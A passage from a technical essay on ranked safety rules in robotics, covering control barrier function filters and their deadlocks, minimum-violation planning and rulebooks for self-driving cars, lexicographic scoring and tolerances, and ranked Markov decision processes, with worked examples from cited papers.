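where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a constant that the designer sets. If *α* is 1 per second, a robot 2 m from a wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s. At 0.5 m it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at the wall it may not approach at all. The margin can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, as long as the robot can carry out the commands. For a heavy robot that brakes slowly, *h* must also take its speed into account.

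At every cycle, the controller solves a small quadratic program:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² subject to *ḣ* ≥ −*αh*,

where *u*_des is the command that the task requires. A veto layer would reject an unsafe command outright, but this filter makes the smallest change that renders it safe. For a robot that can move at once in any direction, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give a solution that amounts to a simple rule. If the desired velocity respects the limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it removes just enough of the velocity towards the obstacle. Safety is a hard constraint here, and the task gets whatever motion remains.

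### When the margins conflict

Barrier conditions can contradict one another, as the distances to Anna and Ben did. In *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) considered a robot that is already inside one danger zone and must also stay out of a worse one. They kept the condition for the worse zone as a hard constraint and compared two ways of relaxing the condition for the lesser zone. The simpler method adds slack to that condition and penalises the slack. The hierarchical method first calculates how fast the robot would leave the lesser zone if that were the only constraint, then penalises any departure from that rate.

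The team tested both controllers on the A1, a four-legged robot. Heavy boxes marked the worse zone, and artificial turf with a light box in the middle marked the lesser one. The robot reached its goal with both controllers, but it walked into the light box when using the simpler one and went around the box when using the hierarchical one.

Only the first rank was strict in this experiment. A weight still determined how far the robot would stray from its route to leave the turf, and in simulation a large weight sent it so far off course that it had difficulty returning. Lee and colleagues chose the weight by simulating many random values. With more than two zones, they found that a single program was too sensitive to its weights and could reduce a minor violation while increasing a more serious one. They therefore proposed solving for the zones in order, fixing each zone's slack before solving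 for the next.

*Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot that a person holds by a handle, for example during rehabilitation. The robot is a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm that accepts 1,000 torque commands per second. The controller splits each command into a part that acts on the handle and a part that moves only the rest of the arm. Joint limits and collision avoidance are hard constraints. Below them, the first version of the controller ranks the feel of the handle highest, then a limit on the arm's kinetic energy, then the motion of the spare joint.

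In the first test, the team suddenly moved the arm's resting position by 20 cm. The ranked controller kept the force at the handle as intended but let the arm exceed its energy limit. A single program with the energy limit as a hard constraint kept the arm within the limit but changed the force at the handle. The test therefore compares two orders of priority more than it compares ranking with no ranking. In the second test, the team used a simulated push of up to 25 newtons instead of a person. When the team ranked the energy limit first, the arm never exceeded it to maintain the force at the handle.

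Luo and colleagues treat the limit as soft because nobody knows exactly how much energy injures a particular person. This uncertainty is a good reason to allow some slack, but not to rank the limit below the feel of the handle. Ranking safety first also allows slack when there is no alternative.

### Stuck behind a round obstacle

A barrier function can keep a robot safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s straight towards a goal directly behind a round pillar. The margin *h* is the robot's distance from the pillar's edge, and *α* is 1 per second.

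| Distance to the edge | Desired speed | Fastest approach allowed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0 m | 1 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The desired velocity points straight at the pillar's centre, so it has no sideways part, and the filter adds none. If the robot starts 1 m from the edge, the remaining distance after *t* seconds is *e*⁻ᵗ metres, which is less than 1 cm after five seconds. At the edge, the filter cancels all of the robot's velocity, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal.

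Brooks's robot stalled because a push and a pull nearly cancelled out. Here, the robot stalls even though safety strictly outranks the goal. Uncertainty can also make a robot freeze, but it isn't the cause here, because this robot has the exact position of everything.

This robot avoids the deadlock if it starts slightly to one side of the line, because it slides round the pillar. In other cases, deadlock is more likely because the stuck point can attract robots from a distance, as Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) found in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. In their simulation, the goal was 3 m below the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 m, if one unit is a metre. The controller corrected sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones, which pulled the robot back whenever it began to slide off the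 top of the obstacle. Even a robot that started 4 m to the side got stuck there. According to their stability condition, the stuck point would not have attracted robots if the factor had been below 3.

Mestres and colleagues proved that good design cannot remove every stuck point. They studied a robot moving in a plane with a single obstacle of limited size, and a controller that would always reach the goal if the obstacle weren't there. Under mild conditions, the number of stuck points is odd, so there is always at least one. Of *k* stuck points, (*k* + 1)/2 are saddle points, which a robot reaches only from exceptional starting positions, and the other (*k* − 1)/2 attract robots from all around. The best possible result is therefore a single saddle point. An intuitive reason is that some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot exactly on the dividing line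 passes on neither side.

In three dimensions, the robot may not even come to rest. Mestres and colleagues constructed an example in which it circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, much as Speedy circled the selenium pool.

### Ways out, and their limits

Mestres and colleagues show that changing *α* or choosing another formula for *h* doesn't move the stuck points as long as the obstacle has the same shape. Changing the task's controller can help. For a related type of filter, *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to set a parameter that removes the stuck points or confines them to a small area around the goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a way to train the controller instead. Before training, one stuck point on a round obstacle attracted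 some of the simulated robots. After training, all of them reached the goal, and the one stuck point that must exist in theory appeared to be unstable.

Reis and colleagues proposed rotating the function that measures progress towards the goal as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the function never pulls the robot straight into the obstacle. This freed every robot in their simulations, but their proof does not cover obstacles with hollows, such as a U-shaped desk.

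A robot in a hollow needs a stronger remedy, because it may have to move away from its goal to get out. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines barrier functions with modulation, a technique that bends the robot's motion around obstacles. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) shows a filter of this kind guiding a robot out of a hollow where the standard filter leaves it trapped. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) explicitly requires the robot to move along the obstacle's boundary at or above a set speed, in addition to keeping its margin.

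This works only if the estimated direction along the boundary leads somewhere useful. The minimum speed constraint can also conflict with the others, since the way round one person may lead towards another. A designer would then have to rank the minimum speed below the safety margins, or the robot could cause a collision by continuing to move.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) adds a different constraint, based on a simulation of where the robot's current course would take it. At a stuck point, the simulated course enters the obstacle, which prompts the filter to move the robot sideways before it gets there. According to the paper, this removes the problem altogether.

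*Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) is more cautious, calling deadlocks inevitable for its own method, which uses only local information. It also reports a new kind of deadlock that arises when a robot is modelled by its exact outline and, like a car, cannot move sideways. Poorly chosen settings can cause such deadlocks or leave the program with no solution. The paper therefore recommends using the filter alongside a planner that searches for a whole route. Such a planner would take the robot round the pillar from the start, if any route breaks no rule.

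## Planning a path when some rule must be broken

When a vehicle has broken down in a car's lane, the car cannot pass it without breaking a rule. A car that may never leave its lane will wait until somebody tows the vehicle away. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation to explain minimum-violation planning, in which the car chooses the plan that breaks the ranked rules least. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third, so the car may cross the line to get past.

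In Halder and colleagues' design, an ordinary planner first looks for a plan that satisfies every rule, and a repair step may try to fix a plan that doesn't. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if both fail. Because its plans break rules on purpose, they want a safety operator or an automatic checker to approve each one. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

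### Measuring how badly a plan breaks a rule

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements claim that some quantity is at least zero, such as the car's distance inside the lane line. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment of the plan, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one moment or more. The three rules become:

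- always (no collision);
- eventually (the car makes progress);
- always (inside the left line and inside the right line).

The logic also gives each rule a robustness score, which is positive when the plan satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative when it violates the rule. For "always", the score is the lowest value over the whole plan, because the condition must hold at every moment. For "eventually", it is the highest value, since the condition only has to hold once. For two statements joined by "and", it is the lower of their scores. The violation is the larger of 0 and −robustness.

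Suppose a plan lasts four seconds:

| Rule | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Robustness | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inside the lane (distance inside the line) | 0.5 m | −0.3 m | −0.8 m | −0.2 m | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Eventually past the vehicle (distance beyond it) | −12 m | −6 m | −1 m | 4 m | 4 | 0 |

A second plan that stayed 0.8 m outside the lane to the end would get the same lane score, although it never starts to return. Halder and colleagues scored 21 hand-drawn trajectories this way, starting with the car already out of its lane, and 11 that steered back towards the lane all got the same score. Counting only how long the rule is broken can be worse. At a simulated junction, a car using one such measure drove off the road to make way for an ambulance and never got back into its lane.

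Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. The term needs a weight that sets how many metres count as much as one second, so each rule contains a weighted sum even though the rules are strictly ranked.

### Five plans for the same obstacle

To compare plans, Halder and colleagues round each violation to a small whole number, with 0 for no violation. They give five plans for the broken-down vehicle, here from best to worst:

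| Plan | What the car does | Collision (0–1) | Progress (0–6) | Lane (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | Passes but does not get back into its lane | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | Gets furthest but does not get back into its lane | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| e | Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| d | Stays in its lane and has a collision | 1 | 4 | 0 |

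The first column eliminates plan d, the second eliminates plan e, and the third selects plan b. Plan e comes fourth even though it obeys all the traffic rules, because progress ranks above staying in lane. If the designers swapped these two rules, the car would follow plan e and stay behind the vehicle.

### Rulebooks and pairs they cannot compare

Halder's method needs a complete order, with every rule above or below every other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) drops this requirement. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues worked at nuTonomy and developed rulebooks for its self-driving cars. A rule is any function that gives an outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a rulebook is a set of rules in a partial order. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave their order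 unspecified.

Censi and colleagues advise designers to write each rule with its violation in mind. A speed-limit rule should measure how long the car exceeds the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so briefly. A rule against hitting people should measure the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid a collision. That measure covers the duty "if you are going to hit someone, do it slowly" without a separate obligation.

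Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less. With a complete order, this is the ordinary lexicographic comparison. The difference appears in an example with a car behind an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
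| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| Cross the line by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule about length lowest. The rules about the line and the distance lie between them, with no order between the two. Stopping ranks below every other path, and the shorter path across the line ranks above the longer one. But squeezing past and crossing the line cannot be ranked against each other. Crossing breaks the line rule more, and squeezing past breaks the distance rule more. The only rule above those two is the one against getting blocked, and both paths score 0 on it.

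Two paths tie only if they score equally on every rule, so an incomparable pair is not a tie. Censi and colleagues consider the missing ranking useful because it lets manufacturers decide details that the rulebook's writers don't care about. If a manufacturer ranks keeping distance above not crossing the line, its car crosses the line, and with the reverse ranking the car squeezes past. The team's planner produced both behaviours when they changed the ranking. They also proved that adding a priority in this way never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Adding a new rule is guaranteed to preserve those preferences only if the rule goes at the bottom of the ranking.

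In another of their tests, the choice of ranking determines which of two vehicles a car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when it suddenly detects both vehicles 12 m ahead, moving slowly towards it, one of them in its own lane. At its maximum braking of 3.5 m/s² the car needs 12.9 m to stop, so it will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down before the impact. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way. Under the second ranking, the car takes a harder impact to avoid blame, and because the ordering is strict, it would do so however severe the impact.

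### Whether people agree with a rulebook

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with the judgements of 65 people who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. The participants watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scene in two ways, and picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written and ordered the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these answers.

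The rulebook gave no ranking for 118 of the pairs, mostly because it doesn't specify whether a car should keep its distance on the left or on the right. For the rest, its rankings matched the participants' combined verdict 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The median participant matched the combined verdict 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook did almost as well as a typical person.

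*ScenicRules* (2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same data and found that it differed from people's preferences on about 20% of pairs. The paper attributes a significant portion of this to variation among people. Variation probably explains less than it seems to, because a rulebook that always matched the combined verdict would score 100% however much individuals differed. Variation matters most where opinion is almost evenly divided, because the verdict there is partly a matter of chance. In Helou's data, only 180 pairs were split 60 to 40 or closer. If a rulebook got half of them wrong, it would differ from the verdict on about 5% of all pairs, so much of the remaining disagreement probably reflects a real difference between the rulebook and people's preferences.

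In one *ScenicRules* scene, pedestrians came too close to the car, and people largely wanted the car to hold its course rather than manoeuvre abruptly, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. When the researchers tuned the rulebook to match this preference, predictable driving moved above rules that would have increased safety. Designers should be wary of that result. Helou and colleagues warn that their videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, and that the other road users in them never reacted to the car. Their scenes also had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so the agreement of about 80% applies to only a small part of driving.

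### One search for each rank

A real planner has far more than five plans to compare and must search for a good one. The direct method is to solve for one rank at a time, as ranked motion controllers do. This method is exact if each search finds the true minimum, but *N* ranks need *N* searches, and each has one more constraint than the last.

Halder and colleagues timed two planning methods on 1,750 simulated traffic scenes with 12 ranked rules. The car's physical limits came first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances, and keeping to a schedule came last. Solving one rank at a time took 4.9 seconds on average, while combining all ranks into one score took 0.38 seconds, making it about 13 times faster. Where both methods found a plan, the plans were almost equally good.

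The rank-by-rank method found no acceptable plan in 51.3% of the scenes, partly because of how the team implemented it. Their solver generates random plans and improves on the best ones. To enforce the constraints, it discarded every plan that did worse on a higher rank, which could leave none. The controllers in the previous section avoid this because their constraints are linear, so a quadratic program can find a solution directly, but the problem is not that simple for a car that has to choose between passing on the left and waiting.

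Even the faster method is not yet fast enough for this car. The simulated car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and the team ran the planner on a powerful workstation. They have not tested it on a real vehicle.

### Why no score can represent the ordering exactly

A planner needs only one search if it can rate each path with a single score. Weights on the toddler and the tea failed once the wait grew long enough, and no other formula can combine two ranked quantities into a score that always preserves their ranking if both can take any real value. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) proves this for motion planning, and *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues) credits the general result to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954.

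To prove this, suppose there were a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is always lower for the better option, where *x* is the first-ranked cost and *y* is the second-ranked cost.

1. For any *x*, the option (*x*, 0) is better than (*x*, 1), so *s*(*x*, 0) < *s*(*x*, 1). The numbers between these two scores form an interval that belongs to *x*.
2. If *x* is less than *x*′, then (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*′, 0), so *s*(*x*, 1) < *s*(*x*′, 0). The interval for *x* therefore ends before the interval for *x*′ begins, and no two intervals overlap.
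3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. Each *x* therefore has a rational number of its own.
4. It is possible to list all the rational numbers one after another, but not all the real numbers. There are too few rational numbers to go round, so the score cannot exist.

The proof doesn't apply to a computer, because a computer stores each cost with a limited number of digits. A planner could join the digits of two costs into one long number and keep their order exactly. But this would also keep a weakness of the ordering. Halder and colleagues point out that costs of (3.005, 100) rank ahead of costs of (3.006, 2), although the difference in the first cost is negligible. According to Penlington and colleagues, scores that keep the order exactly, where they exist, generally jump from one value to another, so the standard methods that follow a slope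 downhill can't use them.

### Rounding the costs

Coarser rounding solves both the problem of the score and the problem of negligible differences. Suppose the planner rounds two costs to whole numbers from 0 to 7, which take 3 bits each, and calculates

score = 8 × first cost + second cost.

Option (1, 0) scores 8 and (0, 7) scores 7, so even the worst second cost can't outweigh one unit of the first. The weight of 8 works because rounding caps the second cost at 7. Without the cap, an option of (0, 9) would score 9 and rank worse than (1, 0).

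In the simplest case, a rule is either kept or broken. In an example with two rules, *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) ranks four outcomes from best to worst: keeping both, breaking only the second, breaking only the first, and breaking both. Counting 2 points for breaking the first rule and 1 for breaking the second gives these outcomes scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The paper uses such rankings to predict how other road users will behave, assuming they will break a less important rule, such as the speed limit, to keep a more important one.

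For the broken-down vehicle, Halder and colleagues use 1 bit for collisions, 3 for progress and 2 for the lane:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

Plans b, a, c, e and d score 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48, which puts them in the same order as before. With the 12 rules of the traffic scenes, the score takes 52 bits, so it fits in an ordinary 64-bit number.

Rounding removes any difference between costs in the same interval. Two plans may then tie, or a cost at a lower rank may reverse their order. Plan c makes slightly more progress than plan a, so it ranks higher when the exact costs are compared. After rounding, both have a progress cost of 1, and plan a is chosen because it strays less from the lane. Most drivers would probably prefer plan a too, since the extra progress is small.

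Reversals can also affect other ranks. In a test with eight simple rules and five intervals for each, the rounded solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random problems, such errors became much smaller on average as the team added intervals.

The loss is more serious at the top of the scale, where every violation beyond the last threshold gets the same number. In the traffic scenes, Halder and colleagues recorded only whether a plan led to a collision. If every available plan leads to one, all the plans tie on that rule, and the planner uses the lower-ranked rules to choose between a light bump and a crash at full speed. The team notes that the formula allows more intervals for collisions, and a designer should use them. Otherwise the planner ignores the kinetic energy of the collision, which Censi and colleagues wanted the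 rule to measure.

### Changing the weights during the search

Penlington and colleagues avoid rounding by changing the weights while the planner searches. Their method, Lexicographic Descent, starts with almost equal weights and gradually increases each rule's weight relative to the next. With five rules, the weights are *λ*⁴, *λ*³, *λ*², *λ* and 1, where *λ* grows with each step of the search. For any two plans, *λ* eventually becomes large enough to put them in the right order, but no single value of *λ* is large enough for every pair.

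The planner gives the lower-ranked rules some influence from the start so that they can steer the search towards better plans. If it solved for one rank at a time, it would ignore all the other rules while planning for the first, and it might settle on a plan that leaves no good options for the rest.

The speed of the change was crucial. On a small test problem with two rules, the team started the search from 10,000 different points. When *λ* grew by 10% per step, only 2.5% of the searches reached the best solution. That rose to 73.5% when *λ* grew by a fixed 0.1 per step, and to 100% with the slowest of the three schedules. If the weights change too quickly, the lower-priority rules lose their influence before they have affected the search.

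The team then simulated driving with data recorded on real roads. In 150 ordinary scenes, Lexicographic Descent and the rank-by-rank method tied in 117. The rank-by-rank method had larger violations on average because of a few scenes, including two in which the car left the road and stopped. In a second test, a vehicle cut in ahead of the car in a traffic jam. The car could stop behind it or move into a free lane on the left, and the ranking favoured moving because arriving on time ranked above keeping to the lane. The rank-by-rank method stayed behind the vehicle in all 15 variants. Lexicographic Descent changed lane in 14 and had the better result in 13. In one of the other two, the other vehicle pushed the car onto the shoulder.

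The count of 13 makes these results look clearer than they are, because differences below 0.001 on any rule were counted as ties. Across the 15 variants, the average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and distance from other vehicles, was 0.0038 with Lexicographic Descent and 0.000056 with the older method. The older method would therefore be better on average under the ranking.

The schedule may be part of the reason, because the search stopped after 480 steps, when *λ* had reached only about 2.2. Each rule then counted only a little over twice as much as the next, so the planner could still trade one against another. Penlington and colleagues prove that, with unlimited steps, the search approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the top rule. Rank-by-rank solving has the same guarantee, but neither method guarantees the best result on the lower rules.

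### Keeping the costs separate

Razzaq and colleagues do not use a score. Their planners build a tree of possible paths by trying random movements. For each small region, they keep a set of paths that no other path beats on every criterion, whereas an ordinary planner of this type keeps only the best path and deletes the others.

For example, suppose a robot must pass through a narrow gap, taking the shortest route to its goal while keeping its exposure to a penalized area below a limit. The shortest path to the gap runs through that area and uses up almost all of the allowed exposure. An ordinary planner keeps this path and deletes the longer, less exposed ones, so it can't reach the goal within the limit. A planner that keeps the other paths still can.

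Storing more paths slows the search, especially when there are many costs. When the costs are ranked, the designer must still decide how small a difference in the first cost counts as a tie, as with the distances the NAO robots compared.

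## Near-ties, tolerances and ranked objectives over many steps

Measured quantities almost never tie exactly, so a strict lexicographic ordering seldom gets as far as its second objective. Suppose the consequence engine scores danger to one decimal place and finds two ways to intercept the person who is walking towards the hole:

| Action | Danger to person | Danger to robot |
|---|---|---|
| Step in early | 4.0 | 0 |
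| Step in late | 3.9 | 10 |

A robot that follows a strict ordering picks the second action and destroys itself to lower the person's danger by 0.1. If the simulator's scores vary by about 0.2 from one run to the next, chance largely decides which action scores lower. A more precise simulator would remove the noise but produce even fewer ties.

Designers therefore treat small differences as ties, as with the NAO robot's "good enough" thresholds. They can define "small" in several ways, and the choice can change what the robot does.

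### Three kinds of tolerance

Suppose a robot has three options, lower numbers are better, and the designer is willing to ignore differences in harm of up to 1:

| Option | Harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 |
| b | 0.8 | 2 |
| c | 1.6 | 1 |

The designer could apply the tolerance in three ways:

| Rule | Choice from a, b and c | Choice from b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | a | b |
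| Treat any pair within 1 as tied | None | c |
| Keep everything within 1 of the best | b | c |
| Sort harm into bins of width 1 | b | b |

The pairwise rule, which seems the most natural, gives no answer here. Options a and b differ by 0.8 in harm, so they tie and b wins on cost. Options b and c also differ by 0.8, so c beats b on cost. But a and c differ by 1.6, so a beats c on harm, and every option loses to another.

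A program that compares one pair at a time and keeps the winner would still choose an option. It would end with c if it compared a with b first, with a if it compared b with c first, and with b if it compared a with c first. How much harm the robot did would therefore depend on the order in which the planner happened to list its options.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this rule in 1969 and called it a lexicographic semiorder. He found that some people use it to choose between gambles. They take the larger prize when the chances of winning look similar and the better chance when the chances clearly differ, so their choices can form a cycle.

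Keeping every option whose harm is within 1 of the lowest avoids the cycle, because it compares every option with the same one. The lowest harm is 0, so a and b remain, and b wins on cost. If someone then steps into the robot's path and makes option a impossible, the lowest harm becomes 0.8. That brings c within the tolerance, and the robot switches from b to c, even though the option it lost was one it was not going to take. A slow computer could have the same effect, since a simulator with time to test only half the actions might never find a.

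Fixed bins give the same answer whether or not a is available. Harm from 0 up to 1 goes into the first bin and harm from 1 up to 2 into the second, so a and b tie on harm and the robot chooses b for its lower cost. Halder's planner for the broken-down vehicle rounded its costs this way. But the bins separate 0.99 from 1.01 while treating 0 and 0.99 as equal, and sensor noise can push an option across an edge from one decision cycle to the next. Wider bins make such crossings rarer but hide larger differences. A designer can at least place the edges where the harm changes in kind, for example between a bruise and a broken bone.

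### Ranking totals instead of single actions

A robot makes many choices in a row, and each one affects which options it has later. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of

- the states the robot can be in;
- the actions it can take in each state;
- the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action;
- a reward or cost for each step.

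A solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in every state. Planners compare actions by their Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. They usually multiply each reward by a discount factor *γ* for every step into the future, so later rewards count slightly less.

A lexicographic Markov decision process ranks several rewards and compares policies by their expected total of the top-ranked reward, using each lower-ranked reward only to break ties. Comparing totals can prevent the mistake made by the robot in the grid experiment, whose first move did no harm itself but put the second human out of reach. That move would have had a higher expected total harm than one that kept both humans within reach.

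Near-ties remain a problem because expected totals also seldom match exactly. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, therefore gave each objective a tolerance *δ*, the amount of its total that the robot may give up to do better on lower-ranked objectives. They also let the ranking depend on the state, as does *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025).

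### Dividing the tolerance over the steps

The robot has to spend a tolerance on its total one decision at a time. Wray and colleagues start with all the actions available in a state and go through the objectives in order. For objective *i*, they keep the actions whose *Q*-value is within *η*ᵢ of the best one left:

max *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *η*ᵢ, where *η*ᵢ = (1 − *γ*)*δ*ᵢ.

The factor 1 − *γ* covers the worst case, in which the robot loses the full *η* at every step for ever. The discounted losses then add up to

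*η* + *γη* + *γ*²*η* + … = *η*/(1 − *γ*) = *δ*.

With a tolerance of 10 seconds, the robot may lose 1 second per decision if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 0.1 seconds if it is 0.99.

They tested the method on road maps of parts of ten American cities. A simulated car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 mph. At each step, an alert driver had a 10% chance of becoming tired. While the driver was alert, travel time ranked first with a tolerance of 10 seconds, and fatigue from manual driving ranked second. Once the driver was tired, fatigue ranked first. On a map of central Boston, the policy sent an alert driver along a more direct route and a tired one along a longer route where the car could drive itself.

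The ranking added little computing time. For the New York map, the largest, the method took about 4.5 hours on an ordinary processor, compared with 4 hours for a weighted sum. On a graphics processor, the method took about 9 minutes.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) used the same kind of model to reduce side effects missing from a robot's model of the world. The robot learns a penalty for these effects from feedback while it works, and the tolerance sets how much of its main objective it may give up to avoid them. The method reduced side effects in three test problems.

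### One tolerance for the whole journey

Dividing the tolerance equally among decisions can make it almost useless. Suppose a hospital robot may arrive up to 10 seconds late, and the rule allows it to lose 1 second per decision. At one junction, a 5-second detour would avoid waking a ward full of patients. The rule rejects the detour no matter how many patients are in the ward, even though the robot would use only half its total tolerance and lose no time elsewhere.

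Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein made this criticism later in 2015. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein repeat it in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), where they argue that dividing the tolerance excludes too many actions and can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

The alternative is to apply the tolerance to the expected total cost of the whole journey, measured from the start. The planner first finds the lowest expected total for the first cost. It then minimises the second cost among all policies whose expected total for the first cost is at most *δ*₁ above that minimum, and continues down the list. The hospital robot would take the detour under this rule.

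But the best policy may now have to choose at random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two routes, which one can read as a choice between harm and delay:

| Policy | Expected harm | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe route | 0 | 1 |
| Always the fast route | 1 | 0 |
| Fast route with probability 0.3, otherwise the safe one | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With a tolerance of 0.3 on harm, a robot that may not randomise has to take the safe route every time. A robot that may randomise can take the faster route on three journeys in ten, which saves time and keeps the average harm within the tolerance. However, each of those three journeys causes a harm of 1, more than three times the tolerance, while the other seven cause none. A limit on the average may be acceptable for fuel or travel time, but it is hard to defend to someone who gets hurt.

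A designer can forbid randomness, but finding the best policy without it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Miura and colleagues note that policies without randomness can still be worthwhile when people need to understand what the robot will do.

Their own algorithm allows randomness and saves time by examining only the states that matter. They compared it with a standard method that considers every state, using a simulated rescue vehicle that had to find a survivor on a 5 by 5 grid, a problem with tens of millions of states. The standard method solved none of the 30 random versions within an hour and 2 GB of memory, while the new one solved between 17 and 28, depending on the settings. On a smaller grid, a slight change in the tolerance could make the 2015 method's results jump, while the new method's results changed gradually.

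A tolerance measured from the start also requires the robot to remember how much of the tolerance it has used. If the hospital robot replans at every junction with a new 10-second tolerance, it could lose 10 seconds at each one.

### When chance upsets a threshold

Some methods use a fixed threshold for an objective instead of a distance from the best value. The robot then uses the next objective to choose among all the actions whose expected total meets the threshold. This rule is easy to apply in each state, but it can go wrong when the state the robot reaches depends on chance.

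For example, suppose a robot's expected harm must not exceed 0.5, and subject to that it should be quick. Its corridor is equally likely to be clear or crowded:

| Corridor | Speed | Expected harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 0 | 1 min |
| Crowded | Fast | 0.8 | 2 min |
| Crowded | Slow | 0 | 10 min |

Always driving fast gives an average harm of 0.4, which is within the limit, and an average time of 1.5 minutes. But a robot that applies the limit in each state slows down in the crowded corridor, where driving fast gives a harm of 0.8, and its average time rises to 5.5 minutes. It misses the best policy under the designer's rule because, when choosing its speed in the crowded corridor, it doesn't count the lower harm in the clear one.

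Many people would prefer the slower robot. Under the average limit, low risk in empty corridors can offset higher risk to people in full ones. If the designer meant to protect people in every corridor, the limit should apply to each corridor, and then the slow policy is correct.

Applying a limit state by state can also permit too much. If the robot has already caused 0.4 of harm, an action that adds another 0.4 is still allowed, although the total is 0.8. Preventing this requires including the harm done so far in the state, which multiplies the number of states.

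*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses the worst case instead of an average. In a small simulated world, an agent must bring water within two steps to anyone who asks, but it also earns rewards for a task of its own. The agent grades each action by the least harm it can guarantee from then on, assuming the worst possible next state each time. It may take any action graded 0.5 or more, and it picks the most rewarding of these. If no action passes, it must take one with the highest grade.

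Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent spends one of them on its own task, it won't have enough steps left to replace the water and then serve it. It would have to either miss the deadline, graded 0.2, or poison someone, graded 0. Working on the task therefore gets 0.2, although it would get 1 if judged only by its immediate effect, because it harms nobody right away. Only replacing the water passes.

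When Balogh removed the lookahead, the agent missed deadlines that it could have met. This supports grading actions by what they make possible later, but the world was easy in that its basic grades were 1, 0.2 and 0, so there were no near-ties around the threshold.

### Learning a ranked policy by trial and error

Planning requires the probabilities of the next states, which a robot often doesn't know. With reinforcement learning, it can learn a policy from experience instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapted two common types of learning algorithm to ranked rewards.

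The first type estimates *Q*-values. It keeps a separate set of estimates for each objective and chooses an action in three steps:

1. Start with all the actions.
2. For each objective in order, keep the actions whose estimate is within a tolerance *τ* of the best one left.
3. Pick at random from what remains.

Now and then it tries any action at random, so that it continues to explore.

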